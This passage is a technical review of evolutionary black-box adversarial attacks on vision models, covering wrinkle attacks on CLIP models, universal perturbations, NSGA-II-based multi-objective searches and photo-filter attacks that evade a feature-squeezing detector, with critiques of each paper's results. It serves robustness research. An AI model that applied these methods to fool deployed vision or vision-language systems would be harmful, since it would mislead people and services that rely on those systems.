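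Unlike POBA-GA, the wrinkle attack rewards image quality before the first success, with a weight of 0.3, and stops rewarding the margin afterwards. Two successes of equal quality then get the same fitness whether their margins are 0.001 or 0.8, so the search may settle on a misclassification that a slight further change would undo. The random ripple centres add to this risk because the same settings can succeed with one set of centres and fail with another. Switching formulas only when the margin passes a chosen value, such as 0.2, would be a simple remedy.

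### How much the search added to the wrinkles

Hu and colleagues attacked four versions of CLIP, using each as a classifier that chooses the text label best matching a picture. They used 300 photographs from COCO, ten from each of 30 categories. They limited the attack to 350 evaluations per image, which allowed about 43 generations with a population of 8.

They also asked GPT-4o to rate how natural the images looked. The four-point scale comes from *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which presented an earlier attack on the same kinds of models. The scale covers visual naturalness, physical consistency and how likely the image is to be adversarial. Unaltered photographs scored 3.65. GPT-4o's ratings can't establish what people would notice.

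| Model | Accuracy: unaltered | Accuracy: random wrinkles | Accuracy: optimised wrinkles | Naturalness: random | Naturalness: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 52% | 43% | 2.71 | 2.29 |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 68% | 58% | 2.47 | 2.39 |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 75% | 66% | 2.89 | 2.72 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 53% | 42% | 2.64 | 2.51 |

On each of the four models, random wrinkles caused between 72% and 83% of the total fall in accuracy. On EVA-CLIP, they lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, and optimisation lowered it by another 9. The genetic algorithm could try up to 350 wrinkles on each image, so some of its advantage may come from more attempts. Comparing it with the best of 350 random wrinkles would show how much the breeding itself contributed.

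The optimised images looked less natural than the random ones on all four models, even though the fitness rewards quality. The second stage chooses the best-looking successful attack for each image, but on a difficult image even that attack may need a stronger wrinkle than a typical random one. The fitness also rewards similarity to the original, and a natural-looking crease can make the image less similar.

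Hu and colleagues gave the altered images to other vision-language models, mostly released in 2023, and had GPT-4 score how well the models' captions matched the pictures. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 78.60 to 54.51 and OpenFlamingo's from 70.20 to 30.18. Random wrinkles, without the search, lowered the scores to 56.58 and 33.59. The search therefore helped more against the models it was optimised on than against models it had not queried.

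The wrinkle attack also appears to beat the attack of Liu and colleagues, which changes a scene's lighting with three simulated light sources and uses a weighted sum throughout. EVA-CLIP's accuracy was 84% under the lighting attack and 66% under the wrinkle attack, with naturalness scores of 2.17 and 2.72 respectively. The wrinkle paper's results for the lighting attack, two older attacks and the unaltered photographs exactly match Liu and colleagues' published figures, so its researchers probably copied them instead of rerunning the tests. Because wrinkles and lighting alter a picture in different ways, the comparison can't show whether the staged fitness was responsible for the better result.

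### An ablation that contradicts the formula

In an ablation on EVA-CLIP, Hu and colleagues varied both weights in their fitness function to test what each one does. Changing the balance between SSIM and LPIPS had little effect on the success rate, and the naturalness score was highest when the LPIPS term had a weight of 0.7.

Hu and colleagues report that raising the other weight, α₂, generally increased the success rate and clearly lowered the naturalness score. They conclude that giving quality more weight strengthens the attack and makes the images look worse, and they keep α₂ at 0.3 as a compromise. This result is hard to explain from the formula, where α₂ is the weight on quality while a candidate fails and 1 − α₂ is the weight on the attack score. A larger α₂ should therefore favour better-looking failures and make the first success harder to reach.

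The fall in naturalness is harder to dismiss because α₂ affected more than a few images. EVA-CLIP still classified 66% of the altered photographs correctly in the main test, so most searches on that model failed. For those photographs, the formula containing α₂ directly determined the final image, so a larger α₂ should have made it look closer to the original.

The simplest explanation is that the experiment applied α₂ to the attack score instead of quality. Published formulas do contain such slips. For example, Liu and colleagues add a penalty for visible change to an attack term that is supposed to be high. Maximising the sum would reward visible changes, and minimising it would reward correct classifications, so their software presumably uses a different sign. A larger α₂ could also have had a real but indirect effect in the wrinkle attack, for example by keeping more varied candidates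 in the population.

The wrinkle paper does not resolve the contradiction, which matters to anyone reproducing the attack. If the experiment reversed the weights, the chosen setting of 0.3 would make image quality 70% of the score before the attack succeeds, rather than 30%.

### Attacks that begin with a success

An attacker who sees only labels can't calculate a margin, and so can't rank failed attempts in the first stage. Some attacks therefore start with an image that the model already misclassifies, however obvious the change, and carry out only the second stage.

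*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three attacks of this kind. Each tries restoring altered colour values to their originals and keeps the result only if the image still fools the model. Pointwise tests the restorations greedily. SparseEvo evolves lists of ones and zeros that record which changes to keep. RLGPA adds a small neural network that learns which changes to try undoing next and how many to undo at once.

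The best number of alterations to remove at once changes during the attack. At first, many alterations are unnecessary, so the attack can remove them in large groups. Later, removing a large group usually restores the correct label, so smaller groups work better. RLGPA sets the size of each group as a share of the remaining alterations, normally 0.2%, and the network can halve or double that share.

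In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, RLGPA succeeded on 61% of images while altering at most 1% of the colour values. Under the same limit, SparseEvo succeeded on 25% and Pointwise on 0%. After RLGPA's network had learned from 40 images, the median number of altered values on a fixed set of test images fell from 165 to 23.

An attack that keeps only successful perturbations never loses a working one, but it also can't pass through a failed perturbation to reach a fainter one that also works. The three attacks choose which changes to keep without rewarding smaller changes, so the few values that remain altered may still be noticeable.

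## Limiting visibility and maximising strength within the limit

A staged fitness function first requires a successful attack and then makes it fainter. The ε-constraint method starts from the other aim. The attacker sets the highest acceptable visibility, ε, and searches for the strongest attack that stays within it:

maximise strength subject to visibility ≤ ε

A fixed-budget attack such as the fast gradient sign method solves this problem for one value of ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the result a "constrained" perturbation. The full ε-constraint method repeats the search with different limits, which shows how much strength the attacker gains from each increase in visibility.

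### Reaching the candidate that weighted sums miss

When the attacker measures image quality instead of visibility, the limit becomes a minimum. In the earlier example, no weighted sum could select candidate B, which has a strength of 0.70 and a quality of 0.60. If the attacker requires a quality of at least 0.55, candidate A drops out because its quality is only 0.40. B then beats C, whose strength is 0.40. Moving the minimum selects each of the three in turn:

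| Minimum quality | Candidates allowed | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.40 | A, B and C | A |
| Above 0.40, up to 0.60 | B and C | B |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.95 | C | C |

The method works whether the Pareto front bulges outwards or curves inwards. *Identifying the Preferred Subset of Enzymatic Profiles in Nonlinear Kinetic Metabolic Models*, a study of cell metabolism, uses it instead of the weighted sum for this reason. It also describes a common way to choose the limits, which is to optimise each aim separately, record the best and worst values, and divide the range between them into intervals. In an attack, the range runs from a visibility of 0, for the unaltered image, to the visibility of the strongest perturbation found without a limit.

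Each visibility limit needs its own search, so ten limits need ten searches. An attacker can use fewer queries by starting with the tightest limit and beginning each looser search with the population from the previous one, since a perturbation that meets a tight limit also meets a looser one. A success rate measured on 64 images can take only 65 values, so several candidates will often be equally strong, and the program should then select the least visible.

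A limit is easier to interpret than a weight because it has the same units as the visibility measure. The attacker still has to choose the limit, and the best choice can differ between images and even between regions of one image, as the VIP results suggested.

### Clipping, discarding and penalising

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to clip any change that exceeds it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual formula for projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps along the gradient and clips the image after each one:

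new image = Clip(current image + α · sign(gradient))

Here α is the step size. The clipping keeps every change within ε and every colour value within its valid range. Suppose a colour value starts at 250, ε is 8, and the attack raises the value to 260. The ε bound lowers it to 258, and the valid range then lowers it to 255. GenAttack applies the same kind of bound to its candidates after mutation.

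Clipping suits L∞ because each colour value has its own limit. For L2, the program can multiply the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖ to shrink it to the permitted size. SSIM and LPIPS have no equally simple correction, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the pixels around it.

A program can instead discard every candidate that exceeds the limit. *Tackling Unit Commitment and Load Dispatch Problems Considering All Constraints* (2019), a paper on scheduling power stations, calls this the "death penalty". The method works with any visibility measure, but it treats a candidate just over the limit the same as one far beyond it. If the whole starting population exceeds the limit, selection cannot favour the candidates closer to it.

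A penalty on the excess provides that information:

fitness = strength − λ · max(0, visibility − ε)

The penalty factor λ (lambda) sets the cost of each unit above the limit. Candidates within the limit pay nothing, so the search has no reason to make them fainter. With a minimum quality of 0.55, candidate A falls short by 0.15, and its score depends on λ:

| Candidate | Discard violators | Penalty, λ = 1 | Penalty, λ = 2 |
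|---|---|---|---|
| A | Discarded | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

B wins only if λ is above about 1.67. With a smaller factor, A wins even though it breaks the limit. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024), a theoretical analysis, uses the same kind of penalty and also finds that the best solutions depend on both the factor and ε. The factor should be neither too large nor too small, but the right value usually depends on the problem, according to *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*.

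*A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) describes a stricter convention, in which the penalty grows with the violation and candidates that violate the constraints typically score worse than every candidate that meets them. In the example, A would rank below C only if λ were above 3.67.

A penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the final perturbation meets the limit. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the same warning about attacks that penalise a failure to fool the model, because the search may return an image the model still classifies correctly. An attacker who needs a firm visibility limit should check the final perturbation and, if necessary, shrink it and test it again.

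### Evolving one perturbation for many images

A visibility limit suits a universal perturbation because the attacker adds the same change to every picture. The attacker computes this change from a set of training images and then adds it to images not used in the search (*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, 2025).

Gupta, Khosravy and colleagues (2024) evolved universal perturbations in *Deep Learning Security Breach by Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack (EUPA)*. Each gene in their genetic algorithm was an integer giving the change to one colour value. They compared a constrained version, which maximised misclassification within fixed bounds, with a two-objective version, which also tried to minimise visibility.

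The constrained version appears to have done better. In their impact statement, Gupta and colleagues credit it with breaching GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, and stress the importance of visibility constraints. They don't say there how large the difference was.

The January 2026 follow-up by Wang and colleagues is inconsistent about which version worked better, although three of its four authors also worked on the original. The team describes the constrained version as superior in the introduction and methods section, but in a later passage they write that the two-objective version worked more efficiently and that the follow-up confirms this. They argue for the constrained approach in the rest of that passage, so the claim is probably a slip.

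According to Wang and colleagues, the 2024 attack gave no reward to candidates outside its bounds. They object that this discards useful information about the perturbation's size, and that bounding each pixel separately is too restrictive when the genes are decimal numbers.

These bounds are looser than those in most attacks. Each pixel may change by up to one standard deviation of its value across the training images. ImageNet's colour channels have a standard deviation of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if individual pixels vary by a similar amount, each value can change by about 58 steps out of 255, roughly seven times the common limit of 8/255. Pixel bounds this wide do little to keep a perturbation faint, so the search also needs a limit on the perturbation's overall size.

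### A limit that tightens during the search

Wang and colleagues replaced the zero reward with a penalty and lowered the limit in every generation. Their fitness function is

fitness = Γ − λ · max(0, ‖Δ‖ − ε)

Here Δ is the universal perturbation and ‖Δ‖ is its L2 norm. Γ (gamma) is the expected misclassification, which in practice appears to be the share of images the model gets wrong. The methods section defines ε as a limit on MSE, but the fitness function applies it to the norm, and the published values are also consistent with a limit on the norm.

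The limit in generation g of a search lasting G generations is

ε(g) = 85 · (35/85)^(g/G)

With G = 64, the limits are:

| Generation | 0 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 85 | 68.1 | 54.5 | 43.7 | 35 |

The limit falls by about 1.4% each generation, so the drop shrinks from 1.2 units at first to 0.5 at the end. Wang and colleagues intended the fast early decline to push the search towards smaller perturbations and the slower later decline to leave more room for improving misclassification.

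These norms are hard to compare with those of other attacks because they seem to apply to normalised images, in which the program has divided each colour value by its channel's standard deviation. For a 224×224 image, which has 150,528 colour values, a norm of 85 on this scale means a root-mean-square change of about 13 steps out of 255, and a norm of 35 means about 5.

Evolutionary search has used falling limits before. According to *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022), the ε-constrained method, which temporarily treats solutions that slightly violate a constraint as acceptable, updates its tolerance only until a set "control generation". The search can then spend its remaining generations under a fixed tolerance. Wang and colleagues' limit instead keeps falling until the last generation, so the population never has time to adapt to the final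 value.

They keep λ constant but don't report its value, which anyone reproducing the attack would need. Each batch has 64 images, so fooling the model on one more image raises Γ by 1/64, or about 0.016. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for a perturbation 5 units over the limit is 0.05, about as much as three more misclassified images would add. At λ = 0.001, the penalty is only about a third of what one more misclassified image would add, so it does little to keep the search within the limit.

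The rest of the algorithm is a fairly standard genetic search with a population of 50. It selects parents by tournament and takes each of the child's genes from either parent with equal probability. The chance of crossover falls from 0.9 to 0.4 during the search, and the chance that a candidate mutates falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A mutation replaces about 0.5% of the candidate's genes with new random values. Replacing more of them often destroyed patterns that had worked.

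Wang and colleagues also change the batch of images every four generations so that the perturbation isn't tuned to just one set. Changing the batch every generation made the scores too erratic, because a perturbation that did well on one batch could fail on the next.

### Why keeping the best candidate stopped the search

The first version of the attack used elitism, which normally prevents a genetic algorithm from losing its best result. Here it kept a large random perturbation from the first generation ranked first until the end of the search. Wang and colleagues explain that crossover, mutation and pixel cleaning never altered this candidate, while the cleaning removed useful pixels from its children, which also didn't shrink as fast as the limit fell.

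That explanation seems incomplete, because a falling limit should also penalise the old candidate more heavily in each generation. The way the software stores scores may explain the rest. Wang and colleagues used PyGAD, a Python library for genetic algorithms. PyGAD's *Controlling Generations* says that the library uses elitism by default, and its *Fitness Calculation and Performance* says that the library reuses the best candidate's old fitness instead of recalculating it.

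If this happened in the experiment, the old candidate kept a score from when the limit was 85, while its descendants had to meet tighter limits. Suppose λ is 0.01 and both candidates in this example fool the model on 52% of the images:

| Candidate | Norm | Limit applied | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old candidate, stored score | 110 | 85 | 0.27 |
| New candidate, halfway through | 85 | 54.5 | 0.215 |
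| Old candidate, rescored halfway through | 110 | 54.5 | −0.035 |

The new candidate is equally strong and much fainter, but it loses to the old candidate's stored score. It would win easily if the program scored both under the current limit. The changing batches could cause the same problem, since an old candidate could keep a high score from an unusually easy set of images.

Wang and colleagues solved the problem by turning elitism off and keeping no parents between generations. PyGAD recommends these settings when the same candidate can receive different scores at different times, because they force the program to evaluate every candidate again. However, crossover or mutation can now destroy the best perturbation. Keeping the best candidate but rescoring it in every generation would avoid both problems, though it requires one extra evaluation per generation.

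### Cleaning pixels only above the limit

Gupta and colleagues had already included a pixel-cleaning step in the 2024 attack. After crossover, the algorithm sets some of the child's genes to zero at random, which restores the original colour values. Unlike TM-EVO's noise reduction, this step doesn't check the model's output, so it needs no extra queries but can remove changes that the attack depends on.

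Without elitism, this cleaning would keep shrinking the perturbation after it reached the limit, because every child is cleaned and selection can only choose among candidates that have already lost pixels. Below the limit, a smaller norm no longer improves the fitness, and removing a useful change only weakens the attack. Wang and colleagues therefore switch cleaning off for a whole generation once the perturbation is below the limit. Cleaning resumes if the limit later falls below the perturbation's norm.

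The limit falls by 1.4% per generation, which lowers the allowed squared norm by about 2.7%. If all the altered values were equally large, cleaning would have to restore about 2.7% of them each generation to keep up, plus enough to offset any new changes from mutation.

### What the tightening limit achieved

Over 64 generations, the norm fell from about 110 to about 40. Wang and colleagues evolved the perturbation on GoogLeNet alone and then tested it on two other ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16:

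| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% | 59% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 28% |

The last column divides the fall in accuracy by the original accuracy. The attack success rate is at least this high, because any image that the perturbation happened to correct would cancel out one successful attack in the fall in accuracy. About half of GoogLeNet's 59.4% error rate after the attack comes from mistakes the model made without it.

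The perturbation did more damage to ResNet-50 than to GoogLeNet, the model it evolved on. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the perturbation works across architectures. It could also mean that ResNet-50 is more sensitive to noise of this kind, whatever its exact pattern. Testing random noise with the same norm on all three models would help distinguish these explanations, but they don't report doing so.

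The attack also looks much better than its predecessor on GoogLeNet:

| Measure | 2024 attack | 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the attack | 44.6% | 40.6% |
| Average MSE (0–255 scale) | 393.59 | Under 50 |
| Root-mean-square change | About 20 steps | Under about 7 steps |
| Generations | 1,408 | 64 |

If these figures are comparable, the new perturbation is stronger and fainter, so the old one was far from the best available trade-off. The low MSE is also consistent with the final norm, since a norm of 40 on normalised images corresponds to an MSE of about 35, which is below 50.

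Whether the new search saved time is less certain. It ran for 1/22 as many generations, but the time each generation takes depends on the number of candidates and images. With 50 candidates and 64 images per batch, 64 generations require about 205,000 runs of the model.

The comparison also can't show which change was responsible, because Wang and colleagues introduced the penalty, the falling limit, decimal genes and the other changes together. They credit decimal genes with smoother, more gradient-like changes to the perturbation, but their mutations replace genes with new random values. When they tried adding small amounts instead, the search was too slow. Decimal genes probably don't explain much of the reduction in visibility either, since an ordinary image file rounds colour values to whole steps.

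### Testing the claims about the limit and misclassification

The final norm of about 40 still exceeds the final limit of 35 by about 14%, or about 31% in terms of MSE. The perturbation became much smaller, but the penalty didn't keep it within the limit that Wang and colleagues had set.

They note that the noise had almost stopped changing after generation 48, when the limit was 43.7. The limit fell by almost 9 more units, and the perturbation apparently didn't keep up. A few more generations at a fixed limit of 35 might have closed the gap. If λ was very small, however, closing it may have barely improved the fitness, and extra generations wouldn't have helped.

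Wang and colleagues also report that the misclassification rate rose from 0.5156 to 0.5469 while the noise became fainter. In a batch of 64 images, that is a rise from 33 images to 35, and the first and last generations used different batches. A rate near 50% measured on 64 images has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a 3-point increase could easily come from an easier batch. The figures support the claim that the attack kept roughly the same strength as the noise became fainter, but not that it became stronger.

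The first figure also shows the effect of the starting noise alone. GoogLeNet normally misclassifies about 30% of images, or 19 in a batch of 64. The perturbation shown for generation 1 raised this to 33, and the one for generation 64 raised it to 35. Almost all of the extra errors were therefore present at the start, when the norm was about 110, and the search mainly preserved them while shrinking the perturbation. A baseline of random noise with a norm of 40 is again missing, and it would show how many of those errors needed an evolved pattern.

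Wang and colleagues compare their results only with earlier evolutionary attacks, although an attacker with access to the model can use gradients. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) tested gradient-based universal perturbations on five ImageNet models, including GoogLeNet, and used 10,000 or 500 training images in its transfer tests. The evolutionary search used 16 batches of 64 images, so at most 1,024 in total. A comparison at the same norm and with the same training images would show how much strength an attacker loses by searching without gradients.

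## Keeping both aims separate with a Pareto front

An attacker who uses weights or a visibility limit has to choose them before the search, usually without knowing how much a fainter perturbation would weaken the attack. A multi-objective search postpones that choice. It scores each candidate separately for strength and visibility, and ends with a range of perturbations, from faint and weak to conspicuous and strong.

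### Dominance and the Pareto front

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both aims and better on at least one. A perturbation with a margin of 0.10 and a visibility of 0.30 dominates one with a margin of 0.05 and a visibility of 0.35. It doesn't dominate one with a margin of −0.45 and a visibility of 0.15, which is weaker but less visible.

The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. It includes candidate B, which no weighted sum could select. The unaltered image is also always on the front, since no altered image can match its visibility of 0.

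Dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so storing colours from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255 makes no difference. A search can compare only the candidates it has tried, so its front is an estimate, and perturbations that are both stronger and fainter may exist.

### NSGA-II step by step

The most widely used method for two or three aims is NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002. Baia, in *One-for-Many*, a doctoral thesis on attacks with photo filters, describes how it chooses each generation:

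1. Breed as many children as there are parents, and put both groups in one pool.
2. Find the candidates that nothing else in the pool dominates. They form front 1.
3. Set front 1 aside and find the candidates that nothing dominates among the rest. They form front 2. Continue until every candidate belongs to a front.
4. Fill the next generation with whole fronts, starting with front 1, until the next front is too large to fit.
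5. From that front, take the candidates with the largest crowding distance until the generation is full.

The survivors then breed, and the process repeats. To choose a parent, NSGA-II compares two candidates and picks the one from the lower-numbered front. If both are from the same front, it picks the one in the less crowded region.

Crowding distance measures the gap between a candidate's neighbours on the front. The program sorts the front by visibility, takes the difference in visibility between each candidate's two neighbours, and divides it by the front's range of visibility. It does the same for strength and adds the two results. The candidates at the ends get an infinite distance, so the program keeps them first.

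Suppose the population size is four, and the pool of parents and children contains eight candidates:

| Candidate | Visibility | Margin | Front | Crowding distance | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 0 | −0.80 | 1 | Infinite | Yes |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.45 | 1 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | Infinite | Yes |
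| 6 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 2 | Not needed | No |
| 7 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 2 | Not needed | No |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 3 | Not needed | No |

Front 1 has five candidates, one too many. Candidate 2's neighbours are 1 and 3, so its crowding distance is 0.15/0.60 + 0.35/1.40, or 0.50. That is the smallest distance on the front, so NSGA-II drops candidate 2. Removing the most crowded candidate keeps the survivors spread out along the front.

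The sorting itself needs no queries. Baia's thesis describes it correctly in the text, but the inequality in the ordering formula is reversed, so code that follows the formula would favour crowded regions.

### Choosing one image from the front

The tester still has to pick one candidate from the front. The simplest rule is to take the least visible successful attack, which is candidate 4 in the table. A tester who expects the image to go through JPEG compression might require a margin of at least 0.2 and take candidate 5 instead, without running another search.

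Other rules pick a compromise between the two aims. Baia expresses both aims as scores to minimise and picks the point closest to zero. *OASIS* (2026), an attack on text classifiers, uses NSGA-II to find sequences of attacks that succeed often and change the text little. It then picks one with TOPSIS, a ranking method that favours options close to the best values and far from the worst. Because these rules measure distances, the scale of each score again affects which point is chosen. They can also pick a failed attack unless the tester excludes failures first.

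### The Butterfly Effect attack

Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, tested whether a small change in one part of a street scene could disrupt the detection of objects elsewhere. They gave NSGA-II three aims:

- Minimise the perturbation's L2.
- Minimise the agreement between the detector's original boxes and its new ones. For each original box, the score finds the new box with the same label that overlaps it most, and divides the area they share by the area they cover together. The average over all original boxes is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if every object disappears or gets a new label.
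- Maximise the distance between the altered pixels and the detected objects.

The formula for the third aim multiplies each altered pixel's distance from the nearest object by the size of its change, then averages the results. Doubling every change therefore doubles the score, even though the altered pixels are no further from the objects. This rewards more visible changes, contrary to the first aim.

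The researchers trained 25 copies each of two detectors, YOLOv5 and the transformer-based DETR, from different random starting points. They attacked 16 KITTI images on each copy, using a population of 101 masks over 100 iterations, or roughly 10,000 evaluations per image and model. The population started as 100 noisy masks and one blank mask, which represents the unaltered image. The attacks could change only the right half of the picture, and the researchers looked for effects in the left half.

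The attack made objects on the left disappear from the detections, changed the size of other boxes and created boxes where there was no object. Sometimes it corrected an existing mistake. DETR lost more accuracy than YOLOv5 from smaller perturbations. In one scene, a slight change on the right shrank DETR's box around a car on the left, while clearly visible noise had no noticeable effect on YOLOv5. Doan and colleagues suspect that DETR is more vulnerable because the transformer's attention mechanism connects distant parts of an image. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues inferred from TM-EVO that DETR was harder to attack with faint changes, but they allowed changes to the objects themselves.

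The examples show that such distant effects occur, but not how often, because Doan and colleagues don't report a success rate. Their comparison of the detectors plots only three perturbations from each run, the best on each aim. If the blank mask survives, it will always be best on L2, so one of those three points may be the unaltered image. The agreement score covers every object in the picture, including those on the right, and doesn't count newly created boxes. The typical score of about 0.6 that they highlight therefore can't show how much of the damage was on the left.

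### Searching only the regions a model relies on

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, reduce the number of colour values the search has to cover. Their attack, LMOA, uses a substitute model to calculate a class activation map of the image, which highlights the regions that contribute most to the label. The search can alter only those regions. Its two aims are to minimise the target model's probability for the true label and to minimise L2.

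LMOA replaces NSGA-II with MOEA/PSL, a related algorithm for problems in which the best solutions leave most variables at zero. Each candidate has a list of ones and zeros that marks which colour values change, and a second list that gives the amount of each change. Two small neural networks learn compressed versions of these lists from the candidates that no other candidate dominates. The algorithm breeds some children in compressed form, then expands them to full size. LMOA multiplies the random starting noise by 0.2 so that the first candidates are faint.

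The researchers used a population of 50 for 200 generations, or 10,000 queries per image. From each front, they chose the successful attack with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. They tested 2,000 ImageNet photographs on two classifiers. The results for ResNet-101 were:

| Attack | Access | Accuracy after attack | Average L2 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 77.1% | None | None |
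| Boundary Attack | Black-box | 30% | 0.036 | 125,000 |
| ZOO | Black-box | 10% | 4.82 | 264,170 |
| Fast gradient sign method | White-box | 20% | 0.70 | Not applicable |
| FineFool | White-box | 2.89% | 4.16 | Not applicable |
| ELAA | White-box | 1.02% | 3.89 | Not applicable |
| LMOA | Black-box | 0% | 3.96 | 10,000 |

LMOA was the strongest attack in the table and used the fewest queries of the black-box attacks. Wang and colleagues claim that it made smaller perturbations than the other five, but in their own results its average L2 was about 110 times that of the Boundary Attack and nearly six times that of the fast gradient sign method.

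Some of the baseline figures are doubtful, though. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L2 of 0.70 means that each value typically changes by less than 0.5 on a 0–255 scale, which is implausibly small for the fast gradient sign method. The attacks may not all use the same scale.

LMOA's search also seems to miss the least visible attacks. Inception-v3 already mislabelled one photograph of a vulture as a kite, with 15% confidence, so the least visible successful attack was to leave the image unchanged. LMOA altered it and raised the confidence to 71%. Adding a blank mask to the starting population, as the Butterfly Effect attack does, would have prevented this.

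In a test on 30 photographs, neither ResNet-101 nor Inception-v3 classified any correctly after LMOA. After an earlier multi-objective attack by Suzuki and colleagues, ResNet-101 still classified two correctly and Inception-v3 five. LMOA also produced less visible noise in the examples shown. There is less evidence for the individual parts of LMOA. On one image, there was less noise when the activation map restricted the search. On two images, NSGA-II and another standard algorithm, SPEA2, fooled both classifiers but didn't find perturbations with an acceptably low L2.

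### Evolving sequences of photo filters

The universal attack in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* applies one sequence of Instagram-style filters to every photograph. An outer genetic algorithm arranges the filters, and an inner search tunes their parameters.

The attack selects survivors with NSGA-II's sorting. Its two aims are the success rate and the share of images that a detector flags as adversarial, so neither measures visibility. The detector, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on smoothed copies of the image and copies with fewer colours. It flags the image if the outputs differ too much from the output for the image itself. The designers controlled visibility only by looking at filtered photographs and setting a range for each parameter.

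The researchers evolved the filters on 200 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on another 9,800. The best version fooled the classifier on 63.8% of the new images, and the detector flagged 3.4% of those successful attacks. Choosing filter parameters at random instead of tuning them lowered the success rate to 56.3%. These results used all five available filters without repeats, so the outer search could change only their order.

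By comparison, the detector's designers reported catching 84.5% of adversarial images from eleven other attacks. Filters change an image smoothly, so smoothing may not remove their effect the way it removes fine pixel noise. Running the search without the detector would show how much the second aim contributed.

Baia extended the method to ten filters and used SSIM as the second aim when attacking individual images. One experiment used 80 photographs of faces to attack a model that recognises emotions. With three to five filters, the attack succeeded on 90% to 100% of the photographs. The success rate fell to 70% to 75% when only images with an SSIM of at least 0.8 counted as successes.

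The strength score in that experiment was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with nothing in between. The search still has two aims, but the front can contain at most two different pairs of scores, one for the best-looking failure and one for the best-looking success. Every failure is at least 1 away from zero, so Baia's rule picks the success with the highest SSIM, as long as that SSIM is above 0.

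Most of the queries went to tuning the filters, with little benefit. The full search could use up to 1,610 queries per image. A version that evolved the sequence but left every filter at its default strength needed only 110, and succeeded on 85% of faces with three filters and 95% with five. One of the tuned versions reached 91.25% with three filters (five more faces) and 96.25% with five filters (one more face).

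Baia also attacked object detectors with a limit of 490 queries per image. The table gives mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, for 400 COCO photographs:

| Detector | No attack | Three filters | SSIM | Five filters | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| YOLOv4 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

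More filters made the attack stronger and the images less similar to the originals. These results also depended on the rule for picking the final image, which chooses the candidate closest to zero. The detection score adds up the overlap for every object, so it can reach 10 in a picture with ten objects, while the SSIM term normally stays between 0 and 1. Visibility therefore has little effect on the choice in crowded scenes. For example, a candidate with a detection score of 5 and an SSIM of 0.95 is 5.0 away from zero, so the rule rejects it in favor of one with a detection score of 4 and an SSIM of 0.50, which is about 4.03 away but has much lower image quality.

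In another experiment, Baia added a third aim to the universal attack, a measure of how poorly a neural network trained on ordinary images reconstructed the filtered ones. The attack fooled the classifier on 72% to 80% of new images. However, some images looked dull and sandblasted. The measure didn't penalise this enough, and keeping the aims separate can't make up for a poor measure of visibility.

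### The cost of keeping the whole front

An attacker who needs only one adversarial image doesn't need most of the front. Every image on the front between the unaltered image and the least visible success is a failure, and crowding distance spreads the population along that part too. In the example with eight candidates, two of the four survivors don't fool the model, and each child they produce takes a query to evaluate. Crossing a faint failure with a strong success may produce a fainter success, but NSGA-II doesn't focus the search on the decision boundary, where the least visible success is.

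The front also becomes harder to approximate with more variables, as the results for NSGA-II and SPEA2 on large photographs suggest. A simpler method can do better in such cases, as fixed bounds may have done in Gupta and colleagues' universal attack.

Changing the dominance rule can save queries. Under Deb's feasibility rules, every success ranks above every failure, but successes are still compared with each other on both aims. Williams and Li's sparse attack also prioritizes successful candidates. In the example, the survivors would be 4, 5, 6 and 8, three of which fool the model. Candidate 8 takes the fourth place because it is the failure closest to succeeding, even though its change is the most visible.

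A smaller search space, such as Baia's few filters, also makes the front easier to find, though it limits how the perturbation can look.

The full front is more useful to a tester who wants to know how strength changes with visibility. Ten weighted searches of 10,000 queries each would take 100,000 queries and could still miss the parts of the front that curve inwards. One LMOA run takes 10,000 queries and can return up to 50 candidates. The comparison is fair only if the single run finds perturbations as good as those from the separate searches. Neither Doan and colleagues nor the LMOA researchers tested this.

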